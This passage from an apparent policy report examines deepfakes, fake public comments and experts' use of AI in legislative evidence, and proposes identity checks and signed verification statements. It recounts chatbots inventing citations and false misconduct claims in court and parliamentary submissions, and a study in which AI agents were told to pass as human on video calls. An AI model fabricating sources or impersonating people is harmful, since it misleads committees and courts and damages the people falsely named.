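Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a parliament receives 1,000 clips of experts in a year, 10 of them fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. That detector would perform better than any product did on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, but it would still flag about 50 genuine clips along with 9 or 10 fakes.

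- Of the 10 fakes, it flags 9.5 on average.
- Of the 990 genuine clips, it flags 49.5.
- Of the 59 flagged clips, 9.5 are fake, or about 16%.

Five out of six accusations would be wrong. With a detector that is right 82% of the time on both fake and genuine clips, the parliament would flag about 186 clips, and only 8 of them, or about 4%, would be fake.

The same detectors are much more informative about a clip that staff already have reason to doubt. Suppose Halloran's office has no record of the talk she appears to be giving, and the clerk puts the probability of a fake at 50%. A flag from the better detector would raise that to 95%, and a flag from the weaker one to 82%. So it makes more sense to run a detector after an ordinary check has turned up a problem than to screen everything that arrives. But this assumes that the detector stays accurate on that clip. If the clip has already passed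 through several social media accounts, or the forger tested it on the same detector first, a clean result means very little.

### Whether a faked expert persuades

A fake can fool people about who is speaking without changing their minds about anything else. The study that comes closest to testing a faked expert is *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which appeared in August 2026. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) invented a hit-and-run accident and made a deepfake of a woman saying on a podcast that she saw a local politician at the wheel. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Everyone read a briefing on the accident, and a control group of about 250 saw no video.

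In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as "Dr Anjali Patel", a respected local family doctor, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers who saw either version thought the politician more likely to be guilty than the control group did, and the doctor had the larger effect. Viewers found the doctor's video more reliable than the socialite's, but were no less likely to think it was a deepfake. Someone who fakes testimony from a prize-winning scientist presumably hopes the scientist's standing will make the claim more persuasive in the same way.

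The experiment is only partly comparable to expert testimony, because a medical degree doesn't help anyone recognise a driver. The voiceover made the woman seem respectable and honest, but the experiment could not show whether viewers defer to a fake specialist on a question they can't judge themselves. They may well defer more in that case, since the novice Goldman describes has little else to go on. The viewers also had no other evidence about who was driving, while a committee usually hears several witnesses.

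In the first experiment in the same paper, British viewers found the witness more reliable and less likely to be fake when she had an Indian accent. The researchers had expected them to trust her less. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar. If so, a British committee would find it harder to detect a forged researcher from India than one from Britain. The explanation is tentative, and the study used only one pair of voices.

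Only one of these experiments involved real legislators. In 2020, researchers sent about 35,000 emails on a range of policy issues to more than 7,000 US state legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then among the most advanced language models, wrote the rest. According to a later account by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, the researchers compared how often each kind got a reply, on the theory that legislators wouldn't waste time answering a machine. On three issues, the response rates were statistically indistinguishable. On three others, the response rate for AI-written emails was about 2% lower on average.

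A reply shows only that an office thought the email worth answering, not that anyone believed it or voted differently. The emails also read like letters from constituents, and legislators have a reason to answer constituents whatever they think of the argument. The experiment does show that machine-written text could get through a legislature's ordinary filters in 2020. Some legislators said inconsistencies had made them suspicious, and GPT-3 had trouble arguing a consistently conservative position on gun control. Today's models rarely make that kind of mistake, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find an even smaller difference in reply rates.

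Mila's *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a public event at which the political scientist Jean-François Godbout said that fake content wins few new believers and mainly strengthens existing convictions. This is plausible for voters, who have usually chosen a side, but less so on technical questions such as whether models resist shutdown, where many legislators have no conviction to strengthen. Researchers could test this by showing legislative aides a short clip of a scientist making a claim about AI risk, varying whether the scientist is famous and whether the clip is real, and asking the aides a week later what they would tell their member. Without such a test, the persuasive power of a faked AI expert can only be inferred from evidence about podcasts on car accidents.

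### When members can ask questions

In almost all of these experiments, people only watched, listened or read, whereas a committee can question an expert. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, arranged 200 video calls between paid volunteers and AI agents with synthetic faces and voices. They instructed the agents to pass as human and didn't tell the volunteers in advance that they would be talking to a machine. Afterwards, 80.5% of the volunteers said they had realised it was a machine within ten seconds, and 1% said they had never realised.

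The volunteers mentioned unnatural movement, tone of voice, facial expressions and a look of perfection. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to answer, while people talking face to face take about a quarter of a second. Video and audio detectors did worse than the volunteers. The best video detector was wrong 33% of the time when set to make both kinds of error equally often, and the best audio detector 23%. A text detector working from transcripts was wrong only 8% of the time.

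This is the best evidence that live questioning protects a committee, but it may overstate how well people detect fakes. The researchers asked participants how long they took to realise that the other party was an AI, which revealed the answer and encouraged them to say they had known all along. The faces were stock characters, so no participant saw someone they trusted. An agent that generates its own replies is also easier to catch than a human impostor using a cloned voice and a borrowed face, because the human can answer without a pause and make small talk. The text detector would not help against that impostor either.

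Committees receive much expert opinion in forms that don't let them question the expert, such as written evidence. The relevant experiments for this kind of evidence are those with passive viewers and readers, and their results are much less reassuring.

### Warnings that only half work

A warning might help people who can't spot a fake themselves. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested how much warnings help. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and registered their predictions in advance.

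The first two experiments used a secretly filmed scene in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits in a bar to taking a bribe. Some viewers first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the first experiment, 53% of the warned viewers still judged Carter guilty and cited something in the video as a reason. Among viewers of a control version, in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, 12% did.

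The second experiment added real versions of the scene, played by an actor, and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The third used a different story, in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The table gives the share of viewers in each group who believed the confession because of the video.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bribery confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
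| Real bribery confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Fake meat-eating confession | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Real meat-eating confession | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning usefully cut reliance on the fakes by a third to a half. In each experiment, about half of those who said they believed the video was fake still used it to decide that the person was guilty, so the remaining reliance can't be explained only by people ignoring the warning.

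One explanation is that people dislike incomplete stories. Without the confession, viewers had no account of what Carter did, so they kept relying on it. Another is that some viewers treated the confession as part of the plot, since both Carter and his deepfake were invented. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule this out. The size of the effect in a real hearing could therefore be quite different, but its direction would probably be the same, since Spearing and colleagues found the same pattern with a much larger sample. In their second experiment, even a warning combined with the news that the witness was a convicted fraudster only halved the effect of the video. The warning did reduce belief more for the respected doctor than for the fraudster, which is mildly encouraging for reputable experts who are impersonated.

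Labels seem to work better in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024). The fakes in that experiment showed Joe Biden making statements such as a promise to get rid of all fossil fuels by the end of his presidency. Most Americans already knew roughly what Biden thought, so when a label told them a clip was fake, they could rely on what they knew. Spearing and colleagues similarly suspect that warnings may work better when a fake contradicts what a well-known person has said before. Few legislators know Halloran's views that well. If a clerk tells them only that her clip is fake, they still won't know what she found. Adding that Halloran found no sign of resistance to shutdown gives them her actual finding to replace the fake one.

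The source of a label may matter too. The warning in the first experiment seemed to come from a social media platform, and Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing whether people would trust one more if it came from a fact-checker or the police. Of the 75 warned viewers, 52 believed the bribery video was fake, but only 22 of them gave the warning as a reason. More cited flaws they thought they had seen in the picture. None of these experiments used a signed provenance record, so they can't show whether a Content Credentials badge would change anyone's mind. Viewers who trust their own judgment of a video over a plain warning might well trust it over a badge too.

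### A labelled fake that kept spreading

A label also has to reach people. Just before Canada's election on 28 April 2025, a TikTok account posted a video in which Prime Minister Mark Carney seemed to announce that the government would phase out older cars. Its creator had added a synthetic voice to footage of a real speech about US tariffs. *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, by DFRLab, a research group that tracks online manipulation, traces how the video then spread.

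The post carried TikTok's notice that the creator had labelled it as AI-generated, and the name of the tool that made the voice appeared in the caption and on the picture. This was about as much disclosure as any marking law could require, yet the video got more than two million views and 83,000 shares, and some comments showed no suspicion. Fact-checkers debunked it and the original came down, but four other versions were still on TikTok when DFRLab checked. On X, two posts of the video drew 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. Users often attached notes linking to the real speech, but X put its own "manipulated media" label on only one of the two posts.

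By early May the claim was spreading without the video. A TikTok commentator with almost 200,000 followers presented the car ban as an official Canadian rule, without showing the footage, and got nearly four million views. Another got 2.7 million the same way. Their videos contained no synthetic footage of Carney for anyone to label or for a watermark detector to find.

View counts don't show how many people believed the claim, and nobody knows how far an unlabelled version would have spread. But the claim did spread without its label, which matters for legislatures, where information often travels by word of mouth. An aide might watch a fake clip of Halloran and tell a colleague that one model in five resists shutdown, and the figure might end up in a briefing note. A correction on the original clip wouldn't reach the senator who reads the note, so corrections have to go wherever the figure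 has been repeated.

### Doubt about genuine recordings

Warnings can do harm when they are attached to real videos. In the bribery experiment, telling viewers that the real recording was a deepfake reduced the share who relied on it from 90% to 66%. Clark and Lewandowsky see this as support for the liar's dividend, since a guilty official could get the same benefit by making the claim himself. Their third experiment gives less support, because the same false warning on the real meat-eating confession made no significant difference to whether viewers thought the video was fake or whether they believed it. With about 40 to 60 people in each group, the two results suggest only that falsely calling a video a deepfake sometimes works.

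The general warning didn't make viewers of the real bribery video any more likely to call it a deepfake, but it did make them less sure that Carter was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. A chair who opens every session by reminding members that deepfakes exist could make them doubt honest testimony without helping them identify fakes. Specific warnings can also reduce trust in material they don't cover. In the study with the doctor, viewers who had read that the podcast clip was a deepfake put less trust in the separate voiceover that introduced her.

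Political scientists have studied the liar's dividend mainly as a tool for politicians. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno asked in a 2024 article whether politicians can use deepfakes and fake news to evade accountability. Listeners can also dismiss genuine material as fake without any prompting. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for truthful material that people reject as fake because it doesn't suit them. A legislator who has already decided that AI risk is exaggerated could dismiss a genuine recording of a worried engineer this way, even if nobody at the engineer's company denied it was real.

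As signing spreads, an unsigned recording becomes more likely to be fake, which also makes it easier for people to deny genuine unsigned recordings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the chance that an unsigned recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If nobody signs anything, 810 genuine recordings and 20 fakes pass the detector, so a claim that one of them is fake has about a 2% chance of being right. If the speakers or institutions behind 90% of the genuine recordings sign them, only 81 unsigned genuine recordings pass alongside the same 20 fakes, and the chance rises to about 20%.

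The numbers in this model are invented, and real listeners don't calculate this way. But widespread signing would probably help the chief scientist who was recorded admitting to a skipped safety test, because an employee who leaks such a recording has good reason not to sign it.

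## What experts should disclose about their own use of AI

Experts also use synthetic media themselves, usually for honest reasons. A scientist might post automatic captions with a talk, ask a chatbot to tidy a submission, or speak through a voice clone after an illness. A committee that treated all of this as forgery would be unfair to its witnesses. But several experts have ruined their own evidence by letting AI write parts of it, so a committee can't ignore these uses. The uses differ in how far the words remain the expert's own.

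| Use | Who chooses the words | What a committee could be wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic captions or translation | The expert, in the original | What the expert said, if the software got a word wrong |
| Voice clone with consent | The expert | Who is operating the clone |
| AI editing | The expert, then software | How confident the expert is, if the edit removed a qualification |
| AI drafting | Mostly software, working from the expert's notes | Whether the expert has checked the claims |
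| Avatar that answers questions unsupervised | Software | Whether the expert holds the view at all |

### Captions, translations and cloned voices

At a Senate hearing in April 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal described a street magician who had faked a phone call from President Biden. The man was previously known for spoon bending and "escaping straightjackets", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025). *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), which Tech Policy Press published the day after the hearing, has "escaping scrape jackets" instead. This looks like a speech-recognition error, and it is harmless, but a caption that dropped the "no" from Ruth Halloran's sentence about shutdown would be harmful.

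Anyone who speaks the language can compare a caption with the sound. Translations are harder to check because committee members often can't read the original. A scientist who submits a machine translation should say so and attach the original, so that someone else can check whether an odd sentence came from the scientist or the software.

In July 2024, Jennifer Wexton, then a member of the US House of Representatives, gave what was probably the first House speech in a cloned voice. A rare brain disease had made her hard to understand. According to the radio station WFDD, her staff sent ElevenLabs more than an hour of her old speeches and appearances, and the company built the clone from them. Wexton typed her remarks, moved the text around with a stylus and pressed play, according to the Associated Press article *A neurological disorder stole her voice*.

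Wexton's use of a cloned voice misled nobody about anything important, because she chose every word and had already told colleagues that she was using a text-to-speech app. The remaining risk was that someone else might use the voice, so her team gave only three people access to it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert who welcomes this use of cloning, wants companies to store all the audio their software creates, which would let ElevenLabs establish whether a disputed clip came from Wexton's clone.

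A committee would have to give a witness who speaks through a voice clone time to type. Wexton said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that she could no longer speak impromptu in hearings, and the Associated Press sent her a few questions in advance so that she had time to type. AI agents on video calls also pause before they answer, so a witness who didn't disclose the clone could look like an impostor. If members know about the clone, they can wait for answers, and a clerk can sit beside the witness to confirm who is typing.

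### When software supplies the words

Suppose Halloran writes "We found no evidence that the model resisted shutdown in the settings we tested" and asks a chatbot to shorten it. The chatbot returns "The model does not resist shutdown", and she approves it in a hurry. The committee then receives a much stronger claim than her experiments support. A note that she edited the text with AI would not reveal the change, because she could have written the same note if the software had only corrected the punctuation.

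AI drafting has precedents. Politicians read speeches written by their aides, and companies' witnesses often deliver statements that a whole department has worked on. Committees accept this because the witness has read the statement, agrees with it and can answer questions about it. The particular danger of a chatbot is that it may fill a gap in the witness's notes with something plausible but false, where a careful assistant would leave the gap or ask about it.

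When an avatar answers questions live, the witness can't review its words first. Suppose Halloran's university builds an avatar from her papers, and a committee questions it while she is travelling. Someone asks about a model released last week, and the avatar replies that the model would probably resist shutdown. Halloran has never tested that model. Even if a large label on the screen identified the avatar, the committee would be wrong to record the answer as hers, because she can't agree to an answer before it exists.

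She could read, correct and sign the transcript afterwards, but that would make it a set of written answers, which Senate committees already accept. The record of the April 2024 hearing, for example, includes two witnesses' responses to written questions. So the avatar would be useful mainly for searching her papers.

### Demonstrations that can become fakes

Some people use fake recordings of themselves to warn about the technology. Senator Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 by playing an imitation of his voice. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator’s Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had written the text and a voice application trained on his floor speeches had read it out. "That voice was not mine. The words were not mine," he then explained, in a clip broadcast by NPR (2023). He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed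 Ukraine's surrender, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

Cutting the explanation from the recording leaves a deepfake of Senator Blumenthal, and anyone can make that cut without AI. The clip would also have an unusually good source, since it comes from a real hearing. In *Transcript*, a rush transcript, Hendrix (2023) printed the cloned speech under Blumenthal's name and advised readers to confirm quotes against the video. A reader who did so would have heard what sounded like Blumenthal saying those words, and would have had to keep listening to learn that the voice was cloned.

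The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson took a similar risk in October 2025, when an episode of his show StarTalk opened with a synthetic Tyson concluding that the Earth might be flat. *Neil deGrasse Tyson shows how AI can be used to mislead* (Good, 2025) reports that the real Tyson then appeared and said, "That's not me. It was never me." If StarTalk had signed the episode and somebody had cut out the opening with compatible software, the provenance record would have correctly traced the flat-Earth clip to Tyson's own show.

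People have cut Tyson's words misleadingly before. In 2023 an Instagram account took a joke about the moon landing from an interview in which he rejected the conspiracy theory, and presented it as a confession that NASA had faked the landing, according to PolitiFact's *Neil deGrasse Tyson did not expose NASA conspiracy about moon landing*. The StarTalk episode also led some viewers to doubt that footage of the real Tyson was authentic, and one was "honestly convinced the second segment was also a deepfake".

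The April 2024 hearing included a safer demonstration. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, asked the room to guess which of three clips were real. He then played the clips, in which Blumenthal claimed to be a devoted fan of the Red Sox, the Royals and the Yankees, and revealed that all three were fake. The listeners knew beforehand that they might hear a fake, and a clip heard out of context could mislead people only about which baseball team Blumenthal supports.

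Blumenthal also played the fake Biden call at that hearing. Iyer's transcript prints the call's words under the heading "Audio impersonation of President Joe Biden", so anyone who copies the passage with its heading also copies the warning. The official record notes only that a video was shown. That prevents misquotation, but later readers can't learn from that passage what the senators heard. Iyer's method is better, and the equivalent on video is a caption that stays on screen while the fake is speaking. The caption spoils the surprise that made Blumenthal's and Tyson's demonstrations effective, and someone determined can crop it out, but it protects against people who share a short clip without thinking.

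### Invented sources in genuine evidence

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, filed an expert declaration in November 2024 in support of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. It cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had written bullet points, with "[cite]" wherever he meant to add a source later, and asked GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs. The model replaced the placeholders with invented sources, as the law firm Dechert (2024) explains, and Hancock didn't notice.

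The opposing lawyers found the error. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024) adds that Eugene Volokh, a law professor with no part in the case, confirmed it within days. The memorandum also notes that Hancock himself had suggested in a 2020 paper that people should disclose AI's part in their communication.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration in January 2025. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, accepts that the mistake was innocent and does not fault Hancock for using AI in research. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and Provinzino wrote that the fake sources shattered "his credibility with this Court". The state still had a second expert, and the judge refused to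 block the law in a ruling the same day, as the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* records. The Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal in February 2026 because one of the plaintiffs had waited 16 months to ask for the law to be blocked, according to Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026).

In August 2026 a federal judge excluded an expert's report submitted for a plaintiff in Tacoma, Washington, because it contained invented citations. That left too little evidence for a trial, so the judge permanently dismissed the claims. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer had helped prepare the expert reports. The lawyer eventually conceded that the false citations came from two AI tools that she said she did not understand how to use. The experts apparently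 hadn't checked the citations.

AI can invent misconduct as well as articles. In 2023 a group of accounting academics urged an Australian parliamentary inquiry to consider breaking up the big four consultancy firms, using case studies from Google's chatbot Bard as support. The case studies accused KPMG of complicity in a wage theft scandal at 7-Eleven and Deloitte of falsifying the accounts of Patisserie Valerie, a company it had never audited. The Guardian's *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms* (2023) reports that the firms complained, but parliamentary privilege protected the false claims from defamation suits.

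James Guthrie, an emeritus professor, took responsibility and excused his co-authors. He had started using Bard that week. The inquiry replaced both affected submissions, and the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists the superseded versions and seven replies from the four firms. Guthrie wrote that he now realised AI could produce "authoritative-sounding output that can be incorrect, incomplete or biased". His statement repeats, almost word for word, a warning that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had added to its advice for authors that May.

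The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) report, which the White House released in May 2025, was "riddled with hallucinated citations", according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues*. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies didn't exist. One listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as its first author, but she said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed the errors on formatting and posted a corrected version.

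South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy after the news outlet News24 discovered that some of its academic sources were fictitious. The government had published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026. ITWeb (2026) reports as many as six fictitious sources, while the law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at no less than 10% of the academic references. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the withdrawal on 26 April and said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

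Malatsi thought AI-generated citations had most likely been included without being checked, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). The department suspended two officials during an investigation. It had hoped to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, but van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reports that the draft is now due to reach the cabinet by March and will open for public comment only after that. In late November, the officials rewriting it told MPs they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). A few invented references may therefore have delayed public consultation by about a year.

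Hancock and Guthrie both stood by their main arguments, and they may have been right to, since a conclusion can be true even if a source cited for it doesn't exist. But in Guthrie's case, the invented scandals were part of the evidence that the firms needed breaking up. Hancock offered a real article to replace one of the fake citations and support his claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. The opposing lawyers quoted the article as saying that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. The quotation seems to weaken his claim, though the lawyers had an interest in reading the article unfavourably.

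### Rules for witnesses and authors

Journals have the most developed rules. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals to require authors to disclose AI assistance, and not to accept a chatbot as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, asks authors to document their use of language models but exempts copy-editing. Separating editing from drafting in this way is sensible as long as authors check that the edits have kept their caveats. The European academies' code of conduct for research, revised in 2023, lists hiding the use of AI in drafting publications as an unacceptable practice.

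US courts rely more on lawyers. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI in drafting and how they verified the results. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) tells lawyers to review their experts' reports carefully before filing them. A New York court went further in October 2024, ruling that lawyers have an "affirmative duty to disclose" AI use before they offer AI-generated evidence. Penalties tend to grow with the size of the lapse, according to Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), but the state lost Hancock's whole declaration over only two invented articles.

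Legislatures traditionally ask about identity and money. The Welsh Parliament asks contributors for their name and email address and whether they are writing as professionals or privately, according to the Senedd's *Guide to written evidence* (2024). US House committees require witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments. Such funding gives members a reason to look for bias in a particular direction. Chatbot use alone does not, so a committee has to ask what the chatbot did for the disclosure to be informative.

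### Three objections to disclosure

Experts who disclose their use of AI may lose trust by doing so. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who said nothing. As with watermarks, scientists who need help with English would be hurt most. But Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use, so staying silent is risky. Wexton's clone was received much more warmly, presumably because everyone could understand why she needed it. An expert who explains what the software did, and why, may therefore lose less trust than one who only ticks a box, though these experiments don't settle that.

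Liars will ignore a disclosure rule, so it can't replace a phone call to the supposed author. But Hancock and Guthrie were not trying to deceive anyone. Both explained the errors in detail once someone had found them, and a direct question about AI before filing might well have led them to recheck their references.

The third objection is that a label will be useless once nearly everyone uses AI. Suppose 900 of 1,000 submissions involve AI in some way, 40 of those contain an invented source, and none of the other 100 do. A clerk who learns that a submission involved AI should raise their estimate of the chance that it contains an invented source from 4% to only 4.4%. This is a good objection to a label that only discloses AI use, but not to a question about checking, because the answer can still distinguish careful users from careless ones even if everyone uses AI.

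### A label or a signed statement

Instead of a label saying "AI was used", witnesses could sign a statement that they have checked every claim and adopt it as their own. The label would have been accurate on Hancock's declaration and Guthrie's submissions, but every false claim would still have been there. Halloran's statement might read: "I used a chatbot to draft sections 2 and 3 from my notes. I have opened every source I cite, and each one supports the sentence it is attached to. These are my views, and I will answer questions about them."

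Hancock's case also shows the limits of a general oath, since he had already sworn that his declaration was true. An expert can easily sign such an oath in good faith without rechecking the references. It is harder to do that with the statement "I have opened every source", because it describes a specific task that the signer will remember doing or not doing. According to the court's order, Hancock normally verifies the citations in his academic articles with reference software, but he skipped this step for the declaration.

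Opening the source matters because a false reference can look right in every detail. The McGill article's author checked 65 references from four YouTube channels that give health advice to older people, and found only five of the papers. The journals, volumes and issue numbers were usually real, so a quick search for the journal would have made the references seem genuine.

The witness is also better placed than the committee to check the references. If a submission has 40 references and two are invented, a clerk who checks ten at random will miss both 56% of the time. At five minutes each, checking all 40 would take the witness a little over three hours, and less if the witness already knows the papers. This is reasonable to ask for evidence that may shape a law, but too much to ask of a citizen who writes two paragraphs about their own experience and cites nothing.

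Submissions with several authors should also include a note of who checked what. Each of Guthrie's two submissions listed three other academics, though he said he alone was responsible for the accusations in them.

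## Practices for hearings, summits and scientific panels

Few witnesses will sign a statement about their use of AI unless a committee asks for one. The US House of Representatives already asks witnesses from outside government to file their testimony in advance, along with funding disclosures, a CV and a note of any position, such as a directorship, in an organisation with an interest in the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). None of these documents would show that someone else had written the testimony.

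### Hearings in Washington and Westminster

House committees must publish a witness's CV and written testimony at least 24 hours before the witness appears if they can, and otherwise no later than the day after the appearance. Early publication protects a committee from impostors better than the CV does. An impostor can copy an expert's CV from her university's website, but if the fake testimony goes online a day early, the expert or a colleague may see it and object.

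The chair of a House committee may put witnesses under oath. In Britain, the *Parliamentary Witnesses Oaths Act 1871* lets any House of Commons committee do the same, and deliberately misleading a committee can count as contempt of the House. An oath may deter a real witness from lying, but it does little to stop an impostor who swears in Halloran's name, because Halloran herself has promised nothing and the impostor may be impossible to trace.

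The House Rules Committee's *Regulations for the Remote Participation of Committee Witnesses* require witnesses to appear in person by default and bar government witnesses from ever testifying remotely. A chair can let an outside expert testify remotely only in cases of extreme hardship or other exceptional circumstances, and only with written approval from the Majority Leader. The witness must stay visible on screen and tell the chair and the senior minority member about anyone else in the room. The regulations don't require staff to check that the person on the screen is the witness.

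They do recommend a technology test with staff before the hearing, which is a convenient time for an identity check. A clerk could call Halloran on a number from earlier correspondence, give her a passphrase and ask her to repeat it when the video connects. This would add perhaps five minutes to the test.

Republicans restored the requirement to testify in person in January 2023, when they undid pandemic practices they disliked. The rule incidentally excludes synthetic witnesses along with some real ones. Roll Call's *Republicans end remote testimony, Democrats worry about diversity* (2023) describes a doctor who testified by video about female veterans' health care and then performed surgery in Seattle, and a wheelchair user who spoke at a closed-door meeting without having to fly. Checking identity with a phone call and a passphrase would address most of the impersonation risk and let both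 of them take part.

British committees are more flexible. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) lets witnesses choose to attend in person or by video link, and committee staff offer each witness a phone or video briefing a few days beforehand. As in the House of Representatives, staff could confirm the witness's identity on this call. Committees choose whom to invite, so an impostor would have to intercept an invitation or persuade the committee to send one to the wrong address.

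Written evidence is more likely than oral testimony to be inauthentic, because anyone can submit it. The UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee* requires contributors to be ready to confirm that the text represents their views, even if somebody helped them write it or they want to stay anonymous. A clerk therefore has a good reason to phone contributors and can do so without implying an accusation. If a committee confirmed only the submissions it planned to quote, the work would take a few hours.

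The guidance also makes authentication harder by asking for Word or another editable format and telling contributors not to send PDFs, so Halloran can't submit her evidence as a signed PDF. Staff need editable text to prepare it for publication. They could still send her a link to the published version and ask her to report any changes, but committees can't usually remove evidence once they have published it, so it is much better to find a forgery before then.

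The minority party on a House committee can insist on calling its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing. This partly replaces the scrutiny an opposing party provides in a trial, because it gives staff on both sides a reason to look into the other side's experts, but it fails when both parties like what a false expert is saying.

### Mass comments

Public consultations have a different weakness, because officials often count the responses and people can submit fake ones in bulk without generative AI. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by the broadband industry, had produced about 8.5 million of them, mostly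 using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who supported the rules had filed another 7.7 million under invented names.

A smaller surge of comments may have influenced a vote on air pollution rules in Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while a typical agenda item draws fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had run the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

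District staff contacted 172 of the people whose names were on the emails, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* puts the number at roughly 175. Only five replied, of whom two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them.

Three of the five people who answered denied sending the emails, but another 167 didn't answer. The false share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from less than 2%, if all 167 had sent their emails, to about 99%, if none had. The district rightly called the result inconclusive.

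Several messages also looked suspicious because they came from a single CiviClick address but seemed to be from different people. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. A shared address doesn't prove forgery, though, because a platform can send an email on behalf of someone who has agreed to it.

AI's role in the campaign is also disputed. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation found it unclear how the campaign had used AI, although GovTech reprinted it under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* describes all 20,000 comments as AI-generated, but the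 Sierra Club had supported the rules and offers no evidence that would settle the question.

No one knows whether the emails changed the outcome, either. Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but this is weak evidence because it comes from a satisfied customer in a sponsored article. Almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

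Replying to the supposed senders worked better in North Carolina. Two county commissioners there answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the constituents wrote back that they hadn't sent them. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign.

### The 37,000 sign-ins in Washington State

In Washington State, people can register for or against a bill on the legislature's website without testifying, and legislators see the totals. The form asks for a name, address and contact details, but The Spokesman-Review found no apparent check that they are accurate. In February 2026 the legislature was considering a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. State senator Victoria Hunt, a sponsor of the tax, discovered that someone had signed her in against it twice. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that a union leader who supported the tax told reporters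 someone had submitted his name at 4:32 a.m., while he was asleep.

Invest in Washington Now, which campaigns for the tax, counted 37,824 duplicate names among the sign-ins for two hearings, 15,573 for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing. Techdirt soon covered the story as *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort*, but the sign-ins were registrations for or against a bill, not comments. Invest in Washington Now conceded that some duplicates might be different people with common names, and a repeated name doesn't show that AI was involved. Wilson (2026), however, reported in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* that the campaign appeared to be driven by an AI-backed system. April Berg, who chairs the House committee, gave a lower count of just over 19,000 duplicates on initial review, according to the Everett Post.

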